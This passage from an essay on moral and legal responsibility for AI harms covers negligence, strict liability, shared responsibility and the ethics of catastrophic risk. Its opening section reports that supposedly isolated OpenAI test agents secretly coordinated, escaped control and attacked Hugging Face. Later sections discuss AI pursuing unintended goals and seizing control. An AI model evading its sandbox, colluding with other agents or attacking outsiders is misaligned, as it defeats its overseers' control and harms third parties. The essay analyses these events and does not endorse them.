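METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls this the first known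 case of a misaligned model in internal use escaping from a frontier company and causing trouble outside it.

On Matthias's argument, nobody is responsible if nobody at OpenAI could have predicted or controlled what the agents did. The agents coordinated through a channel OpenAI had not approved. Sparrow's version of the responsibility gap may fit even better, since the agents seem to have pursued an aim nobody gave them. But Sparrow blames careless programmers, and a developer testing agents on hacking knows what kind of harm they could do if they escaped. That makes it hard to excuse OpenAI on grounds of ignorance, even if it had lost control by the time of the attack.

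On a negligence view, OpenAI is to blame only if it failed to take reasonable care. It counts against the company that agents meant to be isolated communicated on a huge scale, and that it did not identify them as the attackers until a week after the attack ended. But reasonable precautions sometimes fail, so we would also need to know what protections OpenAI had chosen and what it had learned about these agents from earlier tests.

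Under strict answerability, we can reach a verdict without waiting for that inquiry. OpenAI ran the test that led to the break-in, and anyone who tests hacking agents has a duty to guard against harm to outsiders, so OpenAI owes Hugging Face an answer even if its precautions were excellent. It would have to explain what the agents did and why it thought its safeguards were adequate for a test on this scale.

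It is easier than usual to identify who should answer here, because the same company built the agents and ran the test. It can answer for the whole operation without singling out an engineer. OpenAI's report and its temporary pause in some training are the kind of response that strict answerability calls for. But a company that believed it had been negligent, or feared for its reputation, might have done the same, so the response does not show that the view is correct.

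### Who should pay

An answerable developer can avoid blame by showing that it took care, but strict liability would make it pay anyway. Someone must bear the cost of an accident even when nobody is at fault. The moral case for choosing the developer is that it took the risk voluntarily and hoped to profit from it, while the victim did neither. Strict liability also spares victims from proving what went wrong inside a company whose technology they do not understand. The American judge Roger Traynor gave a similar reason in 1944 for making manufacturers liable for defective products.

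Ramakrishnan thinks that ordinary moral intuitions conflict over strict liability and negligence, and he defends negligence mainly by its effects on society. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a digital wallet. It seems wrong to make the developer pay for the theft merely because its model teaches well. A developer that had to pay for every misuse, without being rewarded for all the ways its model benefits others, might withhold a model that does far more good than harm.

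His other main objection concerns disasters too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a developer can release a model in a way that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that has the same chance of causing $5 trillion. If the company is worth less than $1 trillion, either disaster would bankrupt it under strict liability, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. A negligence rule would give it one, because it may avoid liability altogether by taking reasonable care.

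The objection about misuse does little to help a developer whose model itself goes badly wrong. When a model does something that would be a crime if a person did it, Ramakrishnan thinks a jury should be able to infer negligence from that alone. This would make negligence easier to prove and bring the law closer to strict liability in cases like Hugging Face's.

The law might still have to change before Hugging Face could recover its losses. American negligence law protects people against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan wants courts to give developers a wider duty, borrowed from criminal law and the law on deliberate wrongs. He thinks product liability would not solve this problem, because it generally does not cover models that a company uses internally and has not sold or distributed.

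Ramakrishnan thinks any liability rule, even an improved law of negligence, would discourage developers from investigating the dangers of their models, because what they find and disclose may give future victims evidence against them. This problem is worse for AI than for most products because society depends so heavily on developers to discover the risks. Liability can also make a company more reckless if it has already caused a disaster it cannot pay for. The company then has little left to lose and may rush out another dangerous model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

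Lawmakers could reduce these problems by imposing extra damages on developers that fail to disclose harms or to hire independent evaluators. They could also make directors personally liable after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan doubts this would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt, with independent experts checking that they do. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that such regulation might be premature and that the law should rely on liability. He changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities have since begun to emerge.

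His point about incentives also applies to strict answerability, because a developer that must explain what it knew will find this easier if it knew little. Lange's duty of care would help, since under it, avoidable ignorance is itself a breach. But Lange defends that duty only for users who rely on an assistant, and outsiders would need a similar protection.

American lawmakers have so far dealt with parts of the problem. California bars defendants in civil cases from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously, which is a version of Matthias's argument. It also lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. California and New York have passed laws requiring frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents.

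Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025, which would let people sue AI developers under federal rules based on product liability. Another proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would require developers to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce it. In September 2026 Hawley also opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Either bill seems unlikely to cover such a case, because OpenAI was testing the agents internally and had not sold them, and Hugging Face was harmed as an outsider, not as a user.

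## The view that responsibility is shared among many parties

Often no single company is clearly responsible for a harm, as one was in the Hugging Face case. If fraud becomes cheap because anyone can rent a model that writes convincing letters, the model's developer, the firms that build products on it, the banks and the police may all have followed the rules. Some philosophers think harms like this come from a social structure, meaning the laws, markets and habits that many people sustain together. They think everyone who helps sustain the structure shares a duty to change it.

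### Young's social connection model

The political theorist Iris Marion Young developed the best-known version of this view. She begins *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003) with Sandy, a single mother who must leave her flat because a property company has bought the building. Sandy works in a suburban shop and can afford hardly anything nearby. After two months she finds a small flat forty-five minutes' drive away, but she can't pay the deposit of three months' rent because she has spent her savings on a car. She may now become homeless, although she has followed the rules and a letting agent went out of his way to help her. Young calls this an injustice rather than bad luck, because ordinary decisions about buying, building and planning make it predictable that some people will end up like Sandy.

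In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), Young discusses clothes made in sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney, for example, had more than 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries. A factory owner who pays less than a living wage can say that his rivals would undercut him if he paid more. The exporter who hired him is under pressure from the retailer, and the shopper has never heard of the factory owner or the exporter.

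Young calls the usual approach to responsibility the liability model, which covers both blame and paying for damage. It singles out the people who caused a harm and implicitly clears everyone else. She would keep this model, and she thinks managers who hire thugs to beat workers are guilty of crimes. But convicting them does not clear the retailers and shoppers who sustain the trade. On her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure has a responsibility to help change it, even if nobody can trace a particular injury to a particular purchase.

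A court looking for a culprit asks who departed from accepted practice, while Young thinks accepted practice may itself be unjust. Responsibility in her sense is mainly forward-looking, since sweatshops will go on doing harm even if a court punishes some of their managers. People can fulfil it only by acting together, because one shopper's boycott would change nothing. Each participant personally bears part of it, whereas List's company can be responsible when none of its members is. Young's account can therefore cover a developer, a deployer and a user, even though they do not form a single agent.

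Young does not think everyone must do the same amount. In *Responsibility for Justice*, a book published in 2011, after her death, she gives four grounds for expecting more or less of someone:

- **Power** is influence over the process that produces the injustice. A large retailer has more of it than a shopper.
- **Privilege** matters because people whom the structure favours can usually change their habits at less cost.
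- **Interest** gives victims a responsibility too. Garment workers have the most to gain from reform, and they know things about the factories that outsiders don't.
- **Collective ability** is the capacity to organise. Members of a union can act together more easily than scattered customers can.

None of these grounds measures how much harm a person has caused, which Young thinks we usually cannot know. She lets people decide for themselves how much they can do, though others may criticise them for doing too little.

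In *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, Gunnemyr argues that taking part in a structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of responsibility. Some AI cases seem to support him. A country with no AI industry might be the only one able to freeze money that a gang stole with a model's help, and it seems to have a duty to do so. Someone who labels training data for a wage she can barely live on helps to build the model, but she may have no duty to campaign for reform of the industry. Young would say that this worker does share the responsibility but has little power to act on it. The country is a harder case for her. She could reply that the world's banks connect it to the fraud, but then almost everyone is connected to almost everything, and only the four grounds are left to determine who is responsible for what.

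### Buddeberg's use of Young and Apel

Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, finds working conditions in the AI industry similar to those in the sweatshops Young discussed. She draws on *Feeding the Machine*, a 2024 study by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, which describes people in East Africa and South-East Asia who prepare training data. Many have very short contracts, work extremely long hours and earn no more than they need to survive.

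Buddeberg also sees two differences from the clothing trade. Few users realise how much human labour goes into an AI system, and she accuses the companies of hiding it. Shoppers in rich countries can usually do without another cheap shirt, but AI has become almost impossible to avoid. Both differences seem to reduce what we can expect of individual users. She puts more hope in international trade unions, backed by public pressure for stricter regulation and higher taxes on AI companies.

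Buddeberg takes the idea of co-responsibility from the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel. Apel held that everyone who can argue and give reasons shares a responsibility to discover problems, discuss them, and make sure someone is assigned to solve them. Suppose criminals start cloning the voices of people's grandchildren, and the banks expect the phone companies to deal with it, while the phone companies expect the developers to. Nobody has neglected an assigned task, because nobody has assigned one. On Apel's view, those who notice this already have a responsibility to raise it and press for someone to take on the task. Buddeberg stresses that co-responsibility comes before individual duties without replacing them, and that it varies with a person's power to act.

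She applies it to rules as well as tasks. The European Union's AI Act is meant to balance fundamental rights against innovation, and she thinks citizens must keep asking whether it strikes the right balance. She thinks they should also discuss whether anyone ought to build AI with agency and responsibilities of its own. She would use the law to slow development so that people do not lose control of it.

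This discussion faces an obvious problem because much of it would take place on platforms run by the companies under discussion. Buddeberg admits that these companies increasingly control public debate and that the prospects for reform look poor, but she replies that the duty to fight injustice does not depend mainly on the chance of success. That is a good reason to keep trying, but it does not solve the problem. For Apel, a fair decision takes account of the reasons of everyone it affects, and people cannot easily offer those reasons if a company decides who hears them.

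### Principles from climate ethics

In *The future of AI in our hands?*, Persson and Hedlund (2021) take five principles from governments' decades-long debate over who should do most to limit climate change, and ask what each implies about who should steer the development of AI. They do not address blame for past harms.

The principle that polluters should clean up their mess is the hardest to apply to AI, because most of the harm from AI has yet to happen. Persson and Hedlund, who discuss it under the heading of desert, replace past damage with the creation of risk. Those who create risks or possible benefits then have a greater duty to guide the technology. They include companies, governments and people who work with AI. The drawback is that responsibility brings influence, so those who already have the most influence would gain more.

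Ability matters whatever other principle we choose, because nobody can have a duty to do what she cannot do. Persson and Hedlund accept the reverse claim, that anyone who can help ought to, up to a point, since they assume that somebody must do the job. Taken further, it would give the most able an unreasonable share of the burden and an unreasonable amount of influence. People can also acquire abilities, so if there is good reason to involve a group that knows little about AI, others may have a duty to help it learn. Assigning responsibility by effectiveness would pick out much the same powerful parties as assigning it by ability, but a division of work that people find grossly unfair will not be effective in practice.

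Equality and need support the opposite conclusion. Responsibility cannot be fully equal while people differ so much in knowledge, money and power. Climate ethicists often argue on the basis of need that poor countries should carry less of the burden. Persson and Hedlund hesitate to say the same about people who are vulnerable to AI, because others could use these people's lack of responsibility as an excuse to ignore them. They suggest giving vulnerable people more responsibility and correspondingly more influence.

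This suggestion seems to confuse responsibility with influence. Responsibility does require influence, since it makes no sense to hold a board responsible for a club's finances while forbidding it to decide what the club spends. But people can be entitled to influence without taking on responsibility, as a patient should have a say in her treatment without having to run the hospital.

Persson and Hedlund have no separate principle that those who benefit should do more. Young's ground of privilege is the closest to one, although it is based on how easily the better-off can change. The case for strict liability also gives such a principle some support, because it rests partly on the developer's hope of profit. The weakness of a benefit principle is that someone can gain a great deal from a technology and have no means of making it safer.

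### Dividing responsibility for a fraud

Suppose a gang signs up for a marketing assistant and uses it to send thousands of pensioners letters that seem to come from relatives in trouble. The deployer that sells the assistant rents a general-purpose model from a frontier developer, which runs the model using a supplier's chips and data centres. The gang is to blame under the liability model. A separate question is who has the greatest duty to prevent the next fraud of this kind. One plausible ranking follows, with 1 for the greatest duty.

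| | Contribution to the risk | Benefit from AI | Ability to prevent fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Chip and cloud supplier | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Deployer | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| State | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Honest users | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The developer contributed most because it created and sold the ability to write such letters in bulk. The deployer added the mailing tools, and would have contributed most if it had advertised them to people who wanted to hide their names. The supplier provided chips that serve every use of the model. The state contributed only by leaving gaps in the law, and honest users only by paying for their subscriptions.

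The supplier may gain most from AI, since it earns money whichever model the gang picks and can profit while developers lose money. Honest users also benefit, partly because an assistant without strict checks is cheaper and more convenient, and the state collects some tax.

The state is best able to prevent fraud because it can arrest the gang, make banks delay suspicious payments, and require every developer to check its customers. The developer can look for the same kind of letter across many deployers. The deployer can close the gang's account, but the gang can then open one elsewhere. The supplier can cut off a whole company but usually cannot see what its customers write.

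These rankings depend on the details. If the developer had published the model's weights, the gang could have run the model on rented machines without any deployer. The developer would have contributed just as much to the risk but could do little about it, and the supplier renting out the machines might be the only company able to stop the gang. It would still be wrong to excuse the developer, because it chose to give up control. It should have considered that loss before publishing, and it can still help pay for other defences.

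That suggests using the principles for different purposes. Ability is the best guide to who should do each part of the work, while contribution and benefit are better guides to who should pay. The supplier might then fund fraud detection that it could not carry out itself. The pensioners have the greatest need and know how the letters fooled them. They should have a say in how banks and companies warn people, but it would be perverse to make stopping the gang mainly their job.

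### Whether sharing lets the strongest party off

A powerful company might welcome the view that everyone is responsible. Young thinks accusing people makes them defensive, and she recommends her account partly because it lets them take responsibility together "without blaming anyone in particular". *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that her model leads us to play down real guilt, such as that of the American voters who continued the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush.

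Young can reply that she never meant to replace blame, and this works well in the fraud case. She designed her account for harms that nobody can trace, but a developer's records may show which account produced the letters and how many warnings the company ignored. Where such records exist, we can blame the company in the ordinary way. A leading developer also can't easily use the excuse of the small factory owner, who has little power and is close to bankruptcy.

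*Who Is Responsible* argues that each party's responsibility does not shrink as more parties join in. If it did, sharing responsibility would also help the strongest party. Imagine that your rival has fallen into a pit and you recruit a million people to bury him by dropping in one grain of sand each. If we divided the blame by the number of people, each person would bear almost no blame for the murder. On Kiener's view too, a developer cannot reduce its responsibility for fraud by signing up more deployers.

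The same is true of duties to prevent harm. The deployer's duty to check its customers does not reduce the developer's duty to watch for fraud. But if the deployer's checks actually catch nearly every criminal, the developer may reasonably put its effort elsewhere. Compensation is different because victims should not recover more than they lost, so what one company pays reduces what the others owe.

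Young's claim that people can fulfil their responsibility only together is the easiest part of her account to abuse. It is true of a shopper, but a frontier developer can start monitoring its own model without waiting for anyone. Young herself says that shares of responsibility need not be equal and that power is an important reason to expect more of someone. For AI, this should mean that the developer does what it can alone and also joins in work that requires cooperation.

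Giving the most responsibility to the strongest party carries the opposite danger, that it will become even stronger. A developer that has to prevent fraud needs to examine suspicious messages and close accounts. If it also decides what counts as suspicious, and nobody can appeal, it gains more power over everyone who uses the model as a result of its duty. But Persson and Hedlund's principle entitles the developer only to the influence it needs for the task. The developer could do the monitoring while the state sets the rules and hears appeals.

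## The view that imposing catastrophic risk without consent is wrong

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that the leading developers are risking a disaster that would kill everyone. A court can order compensation for the victims of a fraud, but after such a disaster nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Häggström thinks it is morally impermissible for the developers to go on building more powerful models unless they can give meaningful guarantees that these will not kill us all.

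Häggström asks you to imagine sitting in the back of a taxi with two close relatives. The bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the impatient driver offers to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing all four people in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding in August 2025 whether to release GPT-5. Many millions of people would find the model useful, but it might try to take control of the world and kill everyone.

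Häggström admits three differences between the jump and AI development. We know the odds of the jump, but nobody has reliable odds for a new model. The stakes are also far higher with AI, which might do much more good but might also kill eight billion people. Finally, the driver asks his passengers first, while Altman has asked almost none of the people at risk.

Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. The third clearly does, but the other two may not, because the unknown odds might be much better than 1 per cent, and larger benefits count in favour of taking a risk. For example, a passenger might agree to the jump if the taxi were rushing her child to hospital.

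The comparison also holds only if AI is dangerous in this way. Häggström argues that people can build machines far better than humans at whatever it takes to seize control, and that they may build them soon. Such a machine might have goals its makers never intended, and it could reach almost any goal more easily by protecting itself and gathering resources.

### How much risk is too much

Nobody can avoid risk entirely. Häggström would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a 10^-30 chance of a fatal crash, since crossing a street is more dangerous. So there must be a highest probability of catastrophe that a person would accept.

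Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined the "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?* (2023) as the highest chance of existential catastrophe someone would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2 per cent.

Häggström presents the 2 per cent slightly differently. On his account, Aaronson would not halt AI development if the extinction risk were below that figure, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. In his next post, Aaronson separated the risk he would accept from the risk he thought we faced. He thought there was about a 2 per cent chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

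A Faust parameter describes the risk one person would accept, but it does not determine what risk that person may impose on others. A driver might be happy to jump the bridge alone, but it would be wrong to do it with unwilling passengers.

Even a very small risk looks bad when it falls on everyone. If a release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. Häggström takes this figure seriously but does not rest his case on it, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. If we also count future people, of whom there might be 10^16 on a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the expected loss from the same release is 10 billion lives. On some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which include people living in other galaxies, even a 10^-30 risk means an expected loss of trillions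 of lives, and we could hardly justify everyday acts such as crossing the road. Häggström has some sympathy for counting future people, but considers it unnecessary to the argument when AI might kill those alive today.

This caution does not undermine his argument, because he believes the actual risk is well above 10 per cent. Even a 10 per cent risk would mean 800 million expected deaths, and 10 per cent is not a tiny probability. But he does not derive his estimate, and he says developers are responsible for showing that the risk is small.

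Häggström also warns against applying a Faust parameter to one release at a time. If each release carries a 2 per cent risk of extinction, humanity has about an 82 per cent chance of surviving ten releases and a 49 per cent chance of surviving 35. To keep the total risk of 35 releases down to 2 per cent, each could carry only about 0.06 per cent.

This calculation treats the releases as independent, but they may not be. If the 2 per cent reflects doubt about whether such models are dangerous at all, each harmless release is some evidence that they are not, though limited evidence, because later models can do more than earlier ones. Any sensible limit would have to cover all companies' releases together, which no single company can enforce.

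### Wronging people who never come to harm

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the release did not cause a catastrophe. A taxi driver who jumps the bridge against his passengers' wishes and lands safely does not hurt anyone, but his passengers still have good reason to be furious. Philosophers call a risk that never leads to harm a pure risk. In a standard example, a friend plays Russian roulette on you while you are asleep. The gun does not fire, and you never find out.

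One explanation of what your friend did wrong is that people have a right not to be put at risk, as well as a right not to be harmed. In *Risk and Rights* (2012), Steigleder points out that an unlimited right against risk would forbid much of ordinary life, since our actions constantly put others at some risk. He cites several works, including Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), on how hard it is to determine which risks people may impose under a theory of rights.

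*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two solutions to this problem. The first is to set a probability threshold below which the right does not apply. But according to *Risk Ethics*, nobody has proposed a credible way to set this threshold, and it would be implausible to do so without considering the benefits of the activity. A threshold would also let a company take any number of risks just below it. The second solution is to let people infringe the right if they pay compensation. This may work for driving, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

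Steigleder's own solution is that everyone has a right not to be exposed to serious risks without sufficient reason, and also a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. On this view, a developer needs a reason good enough to justify the danger, even if no harm results.

In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, Oberdiek (2012) argues that someone exposed to a risk that never results in harm still loses autonomy, because autonomy requires an adequate range of options. Someone who lays traps along your usual walk takes options from you even if you never step in one, and a drunk driver does much the same to everyone nearby.

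In Jotwell (2013), an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, Anthony Sebok objects that this is only a metaphor, because the victim often has as many choices as before, just with a worse chance of a good result. Kenneth Simons, reviewing Oberdiek's later book for Jotwell, gives the example of a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does. She has suffered a terrible wrong, but the wrong does not seem to be that some of her choices became less safe.

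The risk of extinction from AI resembles the sponge more than the traps, because moving house or refusing to use the model would not protect anyone. Oberdiek could reply that the risk makes every option less safe, but then appealing to autonomy seems to add little to the simpler complaint that someone might kill you.

Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, offer an explanation that fits AI better. They start with residents of Chandler, Arizona, who threw rocks at self-driving cars Google was testing on their streets in 2018. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test."

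Maheshwari and Nyholm understand this complaint in terms of domination, an idea from republican political theory. A slave with a kind master might do whatever he likes, but he is not free, because the master could change his mind at any time. Similarly, people are dominated when their safety depends on someone who can put them at risk at will and with impunity, and they cannot easily leave or object. Compensation does not solve this problem, because it does not remove that power.

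Frontier developers seem to have this kind of power. A family in Chandler could move to another town, but nobody can escape a risk to the whole world. Developers also have wide discretion over their own safety limits. According to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* (2026), nine of the twelve leading companies set thresholds for when their models call for caution, then shifted them under competitive pressure.

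The obvious objection is that people who play frisbee in a park also put others at risk without asking. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination counts against such activities too, but that their benefits can outweigh it. A developer will say that the benefits of AI also outweigh it, and Maheshwari and Nyholm do not say how large the benefits would have to be. Their account also does not explain everything that is wrong with a catastrophic risk. A government programme under close public control might dominate nobody and still be indefensible if it had a one-in-ten chance of ending the human race.

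### Before and after the outcome is known

Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits the risk. The answer depends on whether we imagine people judging the principle before or after they know what happened to them.

Suppose delivery vans save each of a city's million residents several hours a month. The drivers are careful, but each resident has a one-in-a-million chance per year of being killed by a van. Before the year starts, every resident has good reason to accept the vans. During the year, a van kills Ana. Her loss is far greater than the inconvenience anyone else would have suffered without deliveries, and contractualists do not let many people's small benefits add up to outweigh one person's large loss. If contractualists judge the vans after the fact, Ana can reject them, and by the same reasoning someone could reject almost every useful activity.

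In 1998, T. M. Scanlon, who developed this form of contractualism, favoured judging after the fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* reports that he and most other contractualists now prefer to judge beforehand, or to combine the two.

If we judge risks beforehand, it is hard to explain what is special about a catastrophe. Suppose the city replaces the vans with a depot that has a one-in-a-million chance per year of exploding and killing all the residents at once. Each resident's chance of dying stays the same, and so does the expected number of deaths, one per year. Yet many people would find the depot much worse. A contractualist could say that each resident now stands to lose her family and everything she hoped to leave behind, as well as her life. The same is true in Häggström's taxi example, where your relatives are in the car with you.

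An example by Sophia Reibetanz raises another difficulty. A hundred people are working in a field with a hidden mine that is certain to injure one of them seriously. Only one other person can disarm it, and doing so would certainly give him pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each worker faces a 1 per cent chance of injury, so if we compare complaints one by one beforehand, he may refuse, which seems wrong. A developer could use the same reasoning to argue that its certain loss from delaying a model outweighs a one-in-a-million risk to each of eight billion people.

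Some people also face risks from which they gain nothing. In the encyclopedia's example, debris from a plane kills Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern life and lives under a flight path. Jeb had reason to object to the risk even before the accident. Contractualists can reply that he benefits from a general freedom to live as one chooses, even when this puts others at slight risk. Simons suspects that a similar reply by Oberdiek implicitly adds up benefits across people after all.

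A herder who will never use a chatbot is in Jeb's position. The reply about general freedom might satisfy her if the risk were one in a million. It could hardly satisfy her at one in ten, because nobody is better off in a world where strangers may take that chance with anyone's life whenever they think their project is valuable. A dying person who hopes AI will find a cure might accept such odds, as she might accept a dangerous operation, but she would be accepting them for the herder too.

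### Who would have to consent

If everyone agreed to the risk, most of these complaints would disappear. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, thinks we may impose some risks on a person without her consent, but others only if she consents. A serious risk of death seems to require consent. In medicine, doctors must get a patient's informed consent, which the patient can refuse to give.

Häggström doubts that this rule can apply to large engineering projects. If every person had a veto, one objector could stop any project that affects many people, and the technological progress that has made societies rich would end. Without a veto, people cannot opt out, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson says we should not then speak of informed consent. Häggström concludes that developers need the democratic consent of the population. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central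 issue that voters understood, and he says there have been none. He thinks developers need such consent even if their models never kill anyone, because their plans would transform work and the rest of society.

But a majority cannot consent on behalf of the minority. If two of the three passengers vote to jump the bridge, the third still has the complaint she had before. People who lose a vote on taxes can try to reverse it at the next election, but no one could reverse extinction. Many democracies also protect basic rights from majorities, and the right to life is an obvious candidate. A vote would make a developer's decision much more legitimate than it is now, but it would not give each person the choice that the taxi driver gave his passengers.

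It is also unclear who should vote. The leading companies are mostly American, but Americans are only about 4 per cent of the people at risk. Häggström wants regulation in the United States first and binding international agreements soon afterwards. Unelected governments would have to sign those agreements too, and children would have no vote anywhere. An agreement among most of the world's governments might be the best achievable substitute for consent, but it would not be actual consent.

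Aaronson questions whether new technologies need permission at all. He points out that nobody gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to introduce the printing press, electricity or cars, and asks by what right anyone would now take AI away from the people who use it. This is a fair reply to the demand for consent to social upheaval, but a weak one to the demand for consent to a risk of extinction, because the printing press posed no such risk.

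He also warns that opponents of a technology can do great harm. In his view, the campaigners who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s made the world more dependent on fossil fuels and so helped cause the climate crisis. Voters who stopped AI might likewise lose a technology that would have saved many of their lives. But a surgeon isn't entitled to operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would have helped her.

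Maheshwari and Nyholm ask for less than consent. They want people at risk to have some part in the decision, a way to contest it, and institutions that can check those who make it, but they don't require that each person have a veto. A developer could begin to meet this demand without a worldwide vote, for example by accepting an outside body with the power to stop a release. People who opposed the release would still bear the risk, but the company would no longer have full discretion over whether to impose it.

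### What the leaders of the companies believe

A person is negligent if she fails to notice a risk she should have noticed, and reckless if she knows about a serious risk and takes it without good reason. Recklessness is usually considered worse, so it matters what the leaders of AI companies believe about the risks.

Häggström thinks they cannot claim to be unaware of the risk. In interviews in 2023, Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent. Both signed an open letter on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In September 2026, Amodei called for industry and government to pace frontier development before it slips out of human control. The Business Times reports that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk said they agreed.

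These statements would meet even Zimmerman's strict condition for blame, that a person believed an event of just that kind might follow. But they do not show that a leader thought any particular release was likely to be catastrophic. Amodei's range, as Häggström reports it, is for the whole transition to advanced AI and dates from 2023.

To be reckless, a person must also lack a good reason for taking the risk. Häggström suggests several motives for the leaders, including commercial pressure, confidence that they will solve the safety problems in time, and the belief that someone else would otherwise build the technology first. He adds that explaining behaviour does not automatically excuse it. Commercial pressure could not justify the risk, since hardly anyone thinks that a company may endanger the public because its competitors do. The belief that someone else would build the technology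 first could justify it if that belief were true and the rival would be more dangerous.

A leader who sincerely thought the risk was tiny would not be reckless, but might still be acting wrongly. On Oberdiek's view, as Simons explains it, we should judge a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have gathered.

### If the risk is negligible or nobody can measure it

People who consider the risk negligible can accept Häggström's moral argument but reject his estimate. He himself says that a 10^-30 chance of GPT-5 ending civilisation would hardly be worth worrying about.

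Aaronson does not go that far, but he gives reasons to think the danger is smaller than Häggström believes. He finds it entirely plausible that AI will remain a set of tools that can no more plot against us than Windows 11 can. He also doubts that great intelligence is equally compatible with any goal, because education has tended to improve people's aims as well as their abilities. In February 2023 he added that, as far as he knew, ChatGPT had killed nobody. However, a good record on small harms is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe, and models could do far less then than in 2026.

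Other critics say that nobody can put a number on the risk. If they are right, Häggström's double-digit estimate and Amodei's estimate are guesses, and the calculations about 8,000 deaths and 35 releases are only illustrations. Aaronson concedes that his own estimate might rest on "made-up numbers with no further justification".

Part of the difficulty is choosing what to compare a new model with. Simons describes this as the reference class problem, in which a person's risk of dying in a car crash depends on whether we count him as an American man or as a regular smoker. The risk from a new model looks small if we class it with all earlier models, none of which has caused a global catastrophe, but we have no record to consult if we class it with machines more capable than their makers.

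This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it does not show that developers may go ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that almost all real decisions involve probabilities that nobody knows exactly. Steigleder counts any realistic possibility of harm as a risk, whether or not anyone can measure it. Not knowing the odds does not excuse a driver for jumping a bridge.

Oberdiek goes further and says that we must describe a risk in its gravest form, so that we can justify it to the people who bear it. Simons finds it unclear how far this requirement extends. Applied without limit, it would forbid any technology for which someone could imagine a disastrous outcome, so we also need Steigleder's requirement that the possibility be realistic.

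Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, suggests that we can think of risk in terms of what is normal as well as what is probable. To judge risk by what is normal, we ask how far events would have to depart from their normal course before someone got hurt, and we can sometimes answer that without any figures. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a developer can hardly claim that its agents would need an extraordinary chain of accidents to escape a test and attack a third party, though such a chain might still be needed for an attack like that to end in extinction.

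## The view that developers must show safety before they proceed

When nobody can measure a risk, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Critics of a product usually have to show that it is dangerous before anyone takes it off the market. Häggström wants to reverse this for frontier AI by requiring developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model. This is one version of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective measures before scientists have established that a serious threat exists.

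### The parts of the principle

Each version combines a threat, a level of evidence and a response. Suppose a tester suspects that a developer's finished model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. A rule might cover any harm, or only a catastrophe such as an epidemic. It might accept the tester's hunch as evidence, or require a trial in which amateurs got further with the model than without it. It might call for more research, filters on the model's answers, or withholding the model until the developer has shown that it is safe. A version is stronger if it covers smaller threats, accepts weaker evidence or requires a more drastic response.

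The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. If there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures, but the declaration does not specify which measures they should take. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature is much stronger, because it opposes going ahead with activities whose possible harms people do not fully understand. Nobody fully understands the possible harms of a frontier model, so a developer who followed the charter's wording could not train one.

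Häggström concentrates on human extinction, so his version covers a narrow range of threats. It is strong in the other two respects, because he would stop a developer over a credible but unproven danger.

### Gardiner's conditions

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a restricted version that uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Maximin gives absurd advice if we follow it everywhere. In an example from the economist John Harsanyi, you can take a dull, badly paid job in New York or fly to Chicago for a much better one. The plane might crash, so maximin tells you to stay in New York. Gardiner therefore allows maximin only under four conditions, three of which he takes from John Rawls:

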